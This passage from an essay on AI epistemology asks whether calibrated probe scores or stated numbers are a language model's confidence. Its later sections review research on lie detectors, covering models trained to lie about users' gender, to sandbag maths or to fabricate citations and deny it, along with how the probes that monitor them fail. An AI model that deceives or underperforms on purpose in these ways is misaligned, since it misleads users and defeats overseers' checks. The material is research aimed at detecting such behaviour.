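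This objection is persuasive against anyone who insists on finding a single quantity inside the model. Othello-GPT, for example, is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read the contents of the board's squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that later research suggests the model has no single consistent procedure for tracking the board. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict.

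A language model's confidence about Agadir might be a similar patchwork, in which separate habits together make the model behave like someone who is 80% sure. A strict realist would deny that such a model has a credence, while an interpretivist would say that its credence is 0.8. The interpretivist seems right here, because human confidence may be a patchwork too, and we call people confident without waiting for neuroscientists to rule that out.

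### Fit with the world and fit with behaviour

The objection assumes that the score predicts and makes sense of the model's behaviour. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a calibrated probe's scores only have to fit the truth labels. When the model is wrong, the score that fits the labels can differ from the one an interpretation would need to fit what the model does.

A calibrated probe's score can be far from the credence that best explains a model's behavior. For example, the probe scores the goldfish myth at 0.10, but the model acts 95% sure of it. With a credence of 0.95, the model should be willing to risk up to 19 points to win one, compared with only about 0.11 points at a credence of 0.10. If the model risks 10 points to win one, anyone who attributes a credence of 0.10 to it must also suppose that it likes losing points, which is a much worse interpretation than that it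 believes the myth.

On the interpretivist's account, a number is the model's credence only if it makes the model's behaviour reasonable, and a credence of 0.10 makes the model's bets unreasonable. The score of 0.10 might still predict what the model does, because researchers could notice that statements with this score are mostly popular myths and that the model repeats them. But the word "goldfish" in a prompt might predict the same thing without being a credence. Similarly, if Grandma takes an umbrella because she feels in her bones that it will rain, and an app correctly gives a 20% chance of rain, the app's forecast is better than hers but isn't her credence.

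On Lewis's improved version of the Principle of Charity, we should attribute to Karl even the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. If a model learned about goldfish from text that kept repeating the myth, we should therefore attribute the myth to it. The version that Lewis regards as crude might seem to favour the calibrated score, because it aims to find a speaker "consistent, a believer of truths", as he quotes Davidson, and a calibrated probe also leans towards the truth.

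The best interpretation would sometimes be that the model's credence in the myth is 0.10. Suppose the model repeats the myth to users who seem to like it, but bets against it whenever points are at stake. We could then make sense of its behaviour by supposing that it doubts the myth and wants to please people. We would attribute 0.10 because of the whole pattern of behaviour, and the probe's calibration would give us no further reason to do so.

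Tests on facts that the model knows well can't distinguish the two kinds of fit, because a high score is right for both. A change in the base rate distinguishes them even if the model makes no errors, because recalibrating a probe for a different population changes its scores but not the model's behaviour.

### Models without credences

All of this assumes that models have credences. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical position that it is a category error to attribute beliefs to a language model at all. Fictionalists take the milder position that it can be useful to pretend that models have beliefs, as long as we don't think they really do. If the sceptics are right, "The model is 80% sure that Agadir is in Morocco" is no closer to the truth than "The model is 5% sure". Keeling and Street call this a presupposition failure, because each sentence presupposes a kind of state that doesn't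 exist. The observer's estimate of 0.8 is unaffected, because it isn't a claim about such a state.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs may be the models' unstable behaviour. A small change in the wording of a question can lead to a very different response, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing stable goals in light of stable beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. One is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its output often differs from what it believes.

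If the first reply is right, there may be no single answer to how sure "the model" is about Agadir. A probe that scores the sentence "Agadir is in Morocco" outside any conversation wouldn't measure how confident the agent in a particular conversation is. Researchers would have to run the probe within that conversation and compare the score with what the model does there.

Models that work as agents provide some evidence against the sceptics. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a coding agent can divide a task into parts, write and test code, and change its approach when a plan fails. A natural explanation appeals to what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But the agent's goals come from a user's prompt, and its behaviour may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

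There are positions on either side of theirs. Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever infer that models have beliefs because models answer questions, which they think requires beliefs. Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized" attitudes that share some but not all features of human beliefs and desires. A model could then have a state that functions partly like a credence, for example by guiding its choices in one conversation, but isn't the same kind of state as a person's confidence.

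### Confidence without a precise number

A model might also have imprecise degrees of confidence. People often have no opinion about which of two claims is more likely, as Konek illustrates with the future prices of copper and nickel. A precise credence in each claim would settle the comparison, so someone with no view on it doesn't have precise credences in both. One alternative is to attribute only comparisons to the model, for example that it is more confident in Morocco than in Algeria.

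On what Konek calls the measurement-theoretic approach, a numerical credence is just a convenient way to represent such comparisons, and a small number of comparisons fits a wide range of credences. Suppose a model treats Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia as the only places where Agadir could be, and its comparisons are coherent. The table shows which credences in Morocco fit the comparisons as we add more.

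| What the model is more confident in | Possible credence in Morocco |
|---|---|
| Morocco than Algeria, and Algeria than Tunisia | Above 0.33 |
| Also: Morocco than the other two countries together | Above 0.50 |
| Also: Morocco than lottery tickets 1 to 7, but tickets 1 to 9 than Morocco | Between 0.70 and 0.90 |

The first row alone fits a credence in Morocco of 0.40 as well as one of 0.80. The experiments on abstention support comparisons of this kind better than they support precise numbers.

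Treating credences as comparisons doesn't make calibration sufficient either. A calibrated probe ranks the goldfish myth well below "Agadir is in Morocco", even when the model is more confident in the myth.

Another option is to attribute a range. In Konek's example, an urn contains ten balls, between three and seven of them black, and a ticket pays £10 if you draw a black one. You might pay up to £3 for the ticket but refuse to sell it for less than £7. Your confidence in drawing black is then between 30% and 70%, and nothing about you makes it 50%.

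Researchers could look for the same pattern in a language model. Suppose it will pay up to 60 points for a ticket that is worth 100 points if Agadir is in Morocco, won't sell one for less than 90, and consistently refuses to trade at prices in between. A model that instead accepted and refused the same offer at random might have a precise credence but choose erratically. The consistent model is between 60% and 90% confident that Agadir is in Morocco. Probe scores of 0.7 and 0.8 both fit that range, and the model's choices give no reason to prefer either.

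## Is a number the model itself produces more its own than a probe's?

A truth probe is an outside observer's tool, but perhaps a number is the model's confidence if the model itself produces it. Researchers use three such numbers: the probability a model gives to a token such as "Yes", how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and the confidence it states when asked how sure it is. Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, none of these is yet a dependable measure of them.

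### Token probabilities

Suppose researchers ask "Is Agadir in Morocco?" and the model gives these probabilities for the first token of its reply:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 |
| Sure | 0.10 |
| No | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.60. But "Sure" also affirms the claim, and adding it gives 0.70. This counts irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle", as doubt about Agadir. A third rule divides by the total for affirmations and denials, which gives 0.70/0.85, or 0.82. Keeling and Street reject this rule too, because "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 10% chance of writing "Probably" with a 60% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities without changing the claim.

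If nearly all the probability is on "Yes" and "No", the three rules almost agree. A more basic difficulty is that a token probability describes what the model is likely to write. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 arithmetic questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". A model could be certain that 7 is prime and still give "7" a low probability, because 11 and 13 are also correct answers. On these questions, the probabilities GPT-3 gave its answers were much too low, differing from its actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

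### Answer frequencies

Researchers can sample many answers and count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. But the frequencies depend on settings the user chooses. One is the temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Another is top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their total probability to pass a threshold. The table shows how these settings affect a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at a temperature of 1.

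| Setting | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% |
| Temperature 2 | 67% |
| Temperature 1, top-p threshold 0.7 | 100% |

The model's weights are the same in every row, so at most one of these shares can be its credence. Keeling and Street think the principled choice is to use the temperature from training (usually 1) and leave out no tokens. But they find no reason to expect the resulting frequencies to match the model's credences. A model that is 80% sure might answer "Yes" every time.

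In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect the frequencies to match accuracy. They studied base models, which have learned only to predict text, and models with further training. For each question they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 0.7. Base models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics when they answered directly.

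Nobody trained these models to be calibrated in this sense. The explanation starts with the training penalty for a text, which is −log of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability from its most common answer to the others, so that its confidence fell to 0.6, would lower its average penalty by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They assume that training makes such improvements whenever they are easy to learn.

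To make this adjustment, a model must change the probability of its first word, so it needs some information about which answer it will give before it writes anything. Calibration should therefore fail when the model lacks this information. On mathematics problems, base models did become miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step first. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions the add-ons predicted most accurately were the best calibrated.

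This improves on having no mechanism, but the same mechanism calibrates a probe. A strictly proper penalty pulls a number towards a frequency in the data, and credences play no part in the argument. The data here is text that people wrote, so if 95% of passages about goldfish repeat the three-second myth, the penalty is lowest for a model that repeats it 95% of the time. One important difference from a probe is that the penalty shapes the model itself, which has to carry information about its own answers. The result also doesn't cover most of the models people talk to, which have had further training that rewards preferred answers. That training has often made models overconfident, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after it.

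### Stated confidence, and the difference between measuring and eliciting

Asking the model how sure it is avoids the problem of turning tokens into claims. Keeling and Street object that the software draws the reply at random from the model's output probabilities, so a model that states 75% might have stated 60% on another try. Researchers could collect many replies and look at their distribution, but that distribution again depends on the temperature. All three kinds of number come from the same output probabilities, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent instruments.

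The randomness may matter less in practice than this suggests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred the belief that best explained a model's many responses about each case, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace the rest. One reply recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict other responses for the best models, but much less for weak ones. So a capable model's stated number can summarize its responses well, at least in those tasks.

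Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credence from eliciting a calibrated number. Measuring means finding out about a state the model is already in, and the result can be wrong. Eliciting only requires the model to output numbers that match how often it is right, which Lin and colleagues warn it could do "by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They thought it unlikely that the model was copying human confidence, because its strengths in arithmetic were so unlike a person's. That is a good reply to the worry about imitating a human, but the training labels were GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question. "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore get a low label because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications. Such a label is an observer's estimate, based only on the type of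 question and GPT-3's record on it, and GPT-3 may have learned to imitate that observer.

The trained model generalized to some extent. On the questions with several right answers, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 16 points on average, about half the error of its token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the average difference was 19 points, while always stating the same number would have given an error of only 8.5.

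### Training a model to state a probe's scores

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a probe as the observer. They worked with two models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. For each model, they trained a logistic probe on answers to about 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The probe uses the activations between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer to estimate whether the answer will be right.

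They then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence the model had stated with the probe's score. In one response, Qwen incorrectly names York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gives a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed only the number, from 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and after the answer. Another language model discarded responses whose wording no longer suited the number. Finally, Xi and colleagues trained a new model, the student, on 10,000 of the edited responses, and it writes its confidence without a probe.

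The table gives the calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence on TriviaQA and its average over three other sets of factual questions. In the version with averaged scores, every response to a question gets the mean of the probe's scores for that question.

| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Student, probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 |
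| Student, averaged scores | 0.012 | 0.099 |
| Ministral-3-8B, original | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Student, probe scores | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| Student, averaged scores | 0.031 | 0.089 |

When Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen student in the same way but kept the original numbers, its ECE was 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 elsewhere, so the improvement came from the probe's numbers and not the extra training.

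It is less clear whose state the student reports. The main students start from each model's base version, while the probe used activations from the further-trained version. When Xi and colleagues started from the version the probe had used, Qwen's ECE was 0.031 and 0.135, so the choice of starting version made little difference to calibration.

The student seems to draw on something in its own activations, judging by a comparison with another kind of label. Xi and colleagues trained a second student on the share of the 20 responses that were correct. This share estimates the model's accuracy on a question better than the probe's score does, yet the second student's ECE was worse, at 0.093 and 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn to reproduce the probe's scores on new questions because those scores depend only on what the activations contain, but has to memorize any variation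 in accuracy that the activations don't reflect. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Even so, the student may be using information that has little to do with the model's private state. The probe mostly detected which questions Qwen could answer. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher only about 65% of the time. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. For each model's answers, the two predicted correctness about equally well. A model can evidently learn to output a good estimate of its own reliability that another model could have produced just as well. But Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions, so the estimate may depend partly on the model's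 private state.

### Where the student follows the probe, and where it doesn't

Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure with multiple-choice exam questions and asked each test question with the options in four different orders. On some questions, Qwen chose the same wrong answer in nearly every response, whatever the order. Its accuracy on these was 4%, and its average stated confidence was 0.89. The probe's average score on them was 0.67, and the student's average stated confidence was 0.69. Over the whole test, the probe and the student were both well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.030 and 0.023.

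Like a probe that can't distinguish myths from ordinary facts, this probe apparently couldn't detect the errors, so its scores stayed fairly close to the model's apparent confidence.

The student and the probe differed in calibration on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that neither had trained on. Qwen solved 94% of them. The probe still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its scores were far too low, with an ECE of 0.398. It had learned its scale on trivia questions that Qwen answered correctly 73% of the time. The student's stated confidence had a similar AUROC, 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the student trained on the original numbers. Its ECE was only 0.053, so it had learned the probe's ranking without the faulty scale. A model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by always stating a high number, but the result still shows that the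 student doesn't just reproduce the scores the probe would have given.

### A test of whether the student acts on its number

After this training, the model itself computes the observer's estimate and writes it down, so the estimate can influence what the model writes next, which a probe's score could not do. The estimate is also somewhat more coherent than the number it replaced. Coherent confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question add up to at most 1. When Xi and colleagues asked about such answers, the original Qwen's confidences added up to 2.29 on average and the student's to 1.38.

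Xi and colleagues didn't test whether the student's choices changed along with its statements. The original number may have been closer to what guides the model, since Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If the student's stated confidence about York drops from 85% to 66% but it still acts as it did before, training has made that number more accurate about York but a less accurate report of the confidence the student acts on.

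In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that a model's decisions may not match its stated confidence. They let models answer or abstain, with a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on a very hard exam was 0.67. With a penalty of 10 points or more, it should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, but its decisions matched its stated confidence in 26% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues note that a model's real confidence might fit its decisions better than the number it states.

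To test the student, researchers could compare it with the twin that Xi and colleagues trained on the original numbers. The two give equally accurate answers, so a difference in their choices would be hard to attribute to a difference in knowledge. Suppose both answer "York", and the twin states 85% where the student states 66%. In a new chat, the researchers show each model the question and its answer, then let it either stand by the answer or abstain. Standing by it earns 1 point if the answer is right and a penalty if it is wrong, while abstaining scores 0. The table assumes that the twin acts on the number it states.

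| Points lost if wrong | Break-even confidence | Twin | Student, if only its statements changed | Student, if its confidence changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answers | Answers | Abstains |
| 9 | 0.90 | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

The new chat matters because a model that has just written "66%" could calculate the best choice from that number. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates the probability from the choice in a similar way. It asks for a probability five times in a context that mentions no payoffs, averages the replies, and then presents bets, insurance and contracts built around one break-even probability. At a break-even of 0.8, for example, the model would choose whether to pay 100 for a contract that pays 125 if the event happens. If the student's choices shifted in all of these settings,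 the student would probably have learned more than a habit of abstaining in quizzes.

The student might also have become more cautious in general. To check, researchers can use the TriviaQA questions, about a quarter of the total in Xi and colleagues' results, on which the probe's score was higher than the confidence the original model had stated. The student should take more risks than its twin on those questions. If the twin ignores the penalties, as the models Wang and colleagues tested did, the comparison is uninformative, and the researchers would need a model that responds to stakes.

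If the student's choices changed by the right amounts when its numbers rose or fell, it would be reasonable to call those numbers its confidence, even though they began as a probe's scores. Similarly, a traveller who hears a forecast of a 66% chance of rain and plans accordingly is 66% confident of rain, even though a forecaster calculated the number.

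## What can a probe score be used for if it is only an estimate?

Even if a calibrated truth probe's score isn't the model's confidence, it can be used to find which of the model's statements are likely to be wrong, because it estimates whether each one is true. But to tell whether the model is lying, we need to know what it believes, and the probe's calibration is no evidence about that.

### Flagging likely errors

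Suppose a travel company uses a language model to answer customers' questions. An employee can check and correct an answer in one minute, while an error that reaches a customer takes ten minutes to sort out. If an answer has probability p of being true, leaving it unchecked leads to an average of 10 × (1 − p) minutes of work, so the company should check every answer with p below 0.9. For an answer scored 0.8, that average is two minutes.

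This rule works only if p matches how often such answers are true, whatever the model's confidence. For example, the company should check the goldfish myth even if the model is sure of it. The company also needs to calibrate the probe on its own customers' questions, since the right score depends on the base rate of true answers.

Probes can be good at predicting a model's errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems to predict whether a model's written reasoning has led to a wrong answer. On 200 new problems, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. Probe AUROCs were lower for four other models, between 0.72 and 0.85.

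The probe was much less useful for choosing between answers to the same problem. Using it to pick one of 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B gave a correct answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. A probe like this is better for deciding which problems need checking than which answer to accept.

Simpler methods may also work as well or better. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, simple measures of output confidence detected false content better than probes did. The probes' advantage was that they can give a warning before the model writes anything.

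### Mistakes and lies

A common definition of lying is saying something one believes to be false. Whether an assertion is a lie therefore depends on the speaker's belief, while the labels for a truth probe depend on the facts. The table classifies a model's assertions by whether the model believes them and whether they are true.

| | Model is confident that the statement is true | Model is confident that the statement is false |
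|---|---|---|
| Statement is true (ideal score near 1) | Honest and correct | Lie that happens to be true |
| Statement is false (ideal score near 0) | Honest mistake | Ordinary lie |

Even an ideal truth probe can't separate lies from honest statements, as a lie detector must, because it only separates true statements from false ones. If a model says that Agadir is in Algeria, the probe gives the statement a low score whether the model is misinformed or is misleading the user. If the model wrongly believes that Agadir is in Algeria but says it is in Morocco to mislead the user, the probe gives the statement a high score and misses the lie.

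Suppose a model makes 1,000 assertions that a calibrated probe scores at 0.10, so 900 of them are false. The probe would be equally well calibrated whether those 900 were 18 lies and 882 honest mistakes or the reverse. An honest mistake might be an error about an event that happened after the model's training data ended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, therefore argue that a detector of falsehoods should target those the model knows to be false.

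Actual probes may not separate the rows cleanly either. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and films, then judge whether their answers were correct. Lu looked at cases where the model misjudged its answer, such as a model that answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and confidently endorses the answer. In all eight comparisons, a probe fitted only to correctness in one subject and tested on the other tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected.

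This may be because correctness and the model's verdict usually agree, so a readout that follows the verdict also fits the correctness labels fairly well. Such a readout would miss the model's most confident errors, but it might be better evidence of what the model believes. Lu's result covers only confident verdicts, and a yes-or-no verdict need not match what guides the model's other behaviour. To find out whether a probe can be used to detect errors or to identify what the model believes, researchers have to test it on cases where the truth and the model's judgement conflict.

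### Testing lie detectors on verified beliefs

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, so they need to know what a model believed when it made a false statement. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found, for most families, limited evidence that the models held beliefs that contradicted their false statements. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically.

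Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, which between them had seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately gave wrong answers to mathematics questions in English, or invented academic citations, and denied doing so. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a prompt describing it and collected Qwen's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another language model edited the responses for consistency, and the researchers then trained Qwen to produce responses like these without the prompt.

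These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

But the models had learned from examples of such reasoning, so it could have been a habit. To check this, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where a model that believes the user is a woman should write "allée", with a feminine ending. The gender models assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming for 94% of new questions,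 including problems disguised as interview puzzles.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** Another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied.
- **Apollo probe:** This classifier uses activations recorded while the model processes its answer. Its training data consists of factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive.
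- **Did-You-Lie probe:** The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe uses the activations at its yes-or-no reply.
- **Unrelated-questions classifier:** The researchers ask 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement, and the classifier uses the probabilities of the two replies to each.

None of these is a truth probe, because their training contrasts honesty with lying or deception, not true statements with false ones. An atlas also wouldn't help with some of the lies. For example, when a model says it doesn't know the user's gender, whether that is true depends on the model's own state.

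The researchers first applied the detectors to lies that models told in response to prompts. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the specially trained models. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. All the figures are medians.

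| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Apollo probe's problem was its threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest statements, but the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary responses, barely separated them. The special training itself seems to have made the Did-You-Lie probe less accurate. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to conceal the user's gender, this probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were near chance even on this model.

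The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly an artefact of how they verified beliefs. They kept only lies where the model's belief was visible in its reasoning, which the judge reads. The judge might have missed the lies they discarded. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

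### Independent evidence of belief

Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in any such test. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that researchers can already detect somehow. This is less of a problem if the evidence of belief comes from a source the detector doesn't use. The French translations, for example, are evidence about the gender models that doesn't come from their activations or from asking them whether they lied.

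A test of lie detection can turn into a test of fact-checking if researchers infer the model's belief from the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models told while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They treated whatever the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant as its default belief, and left out questions that it got wrong in that role. Leaving those questions out makes sense if the aim is to recover facts that the model has shown it knows, but it also makes every lie in the test a factual error, so a perfect fact-checker with no access to the model would get a perfect score. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a contest with a similar limitation, in which judges could often catch the lies by checking facts without understanding the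 model's intent.

The test by von Klinski and colleagues showed that several probes tracked something other than belief. In one version, they placed a true answer and the character's false answer after the same prompt, which told the model to play the character. For Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC was 0.33, compared with 0.90 when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. Further experiments suggested that many of the probes partly tracked whether a response obeyed its instructions or how likely the response was.

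Researchers can also ask the model in a neutral setting what it believes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions neutrally and again under pressure, and treated contradictions as possible lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Some of the contradictions probably came from random variation between answers.

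A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about its own identity had changed. But when a prompt set up an obviously fictional scene, asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always got it to drop the role. The belief that researchers elicit in one conversation may therefore differ from the model's belief in another.

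### Reading knowledge a model doesn't reveal

A model can also hide what it knows by failing a test on purpose. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a forensic technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and check whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one.

Dingeto's method applies this to multiple-choice questions. It records the model's activations at the last token of each option. The method then takes the questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes the average difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. On a new question, it chooses the option whose activations lie furthest in the direction of that difference.

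When eight models were prompted to give wrong answers, this readout identified the correct answer with a balanced accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer correctly, it reached only 0.28 to 0.40, where chance is 0.25. It also worked with an accuracy of 0.85 on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to hide its knowledge unless the prompt contained a trigger.

Dingeto then used unlearning, which is training intended to remove knowledge from a model. The readout's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never learned. The readout can therefore help distinguish a model that has an answer but doesn't give it from one that lacks the answer.

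It is less clear whether the readout shows what a model believes or only information that someone can recover from its activations. Dingeto counts a model as knowing an answer if it answers correctly when it isn't hiding anything, which is independent evidence of belief. But on every question the model knows in this sense, the true answer is also the model's honest answer, so the readout could be tracking either. The readout does poorly on questions the model doesn't know, which suggests that it doesn't find much truth beyond what the model can state. A more decisive test would use questions on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer when it is honest. If a prompt then told the model to hide that answer, a readout of belief should still pick it.

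A probe can perfectly recover information that isn't a belief the model acts on. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt gives Gemma 2 9B a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model has learned to report truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. A probe recovered the value with an AUROC of 1.000 even when the model lied, but it may only have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt. Steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

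Dingeto's steering result is stronger. Adding the readout's direction to a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model seems to use some of what the readout measures. But the readout only selects an answer, and the experiments don't show whether the model is 55% or 95% sure of it.

For some purposes, the main question is whether information can be recovered from a model. A developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge cares more about whether anyone could still extract it than whether the model believes it. Even then, a low score isn't conclusive because, as Dingeto accepts, light retraining can bring back some of the knowledge that unlearning seems to remove.

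### What a report can say

If researchers have checked only a probe's calibration, they can report that about 80% of the statements it scored at about 0.8 in a particular collection were true. They should describe the collection and the source of the labels. If a new statement from a similar collection also scores about 0.8, they can estimate from that score that it has an 80% probability of being true.

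It is easy to confuse this with two other claims that use the same number:

| Wording | What the 80% describes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Given its score, the statement is 80% likely to be true." | An observer's uncertainty about the world | Calibration on similar statements |
| "It is 80% likely that the model believes the statement." | An observer's uncertainty about the model | Calibration on cases with independent evidence of belief |
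| "The model is 80% confident that the statement is true." | The model's own uncertainty about the world | Evidence that the model acts on this number |

Cooney and colleagues hope that lie detectors will one day support claims like those in the second row, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. This is different from saying that the model is 95% confident it doesn't have the goal.

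Terms that suggest belief are harmless if they are defined nearby. Subhnil and colleagues call their classifier a "confidence probe" but state that its output is a predicted probability of correctness. Yuan and colleagues go further by writing that a model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed. Their evidence is a probe on that step's activations, which has an AUROC of 0.79. When they steered against the probe's direction, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and they conclude that the signal isn't causal. A safer claim is that the activations after the first step help predict whether the answer will be correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* is more careful, claiming only "linear recoverability" and explicitly disclaiming "preserved functional belief".

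Researchers need more than calibration to write that the model is 80% confident in a claim. The model's choices at different payoffs, its response to steering and its scores for related claims should all fit that number, and some of the tests should use claims the model gets wrong. If the evidence supports only a ranking of claims by confidence, researchers can still write that the model is more confident that Agadir is in Morocco than that it is in Algeria.
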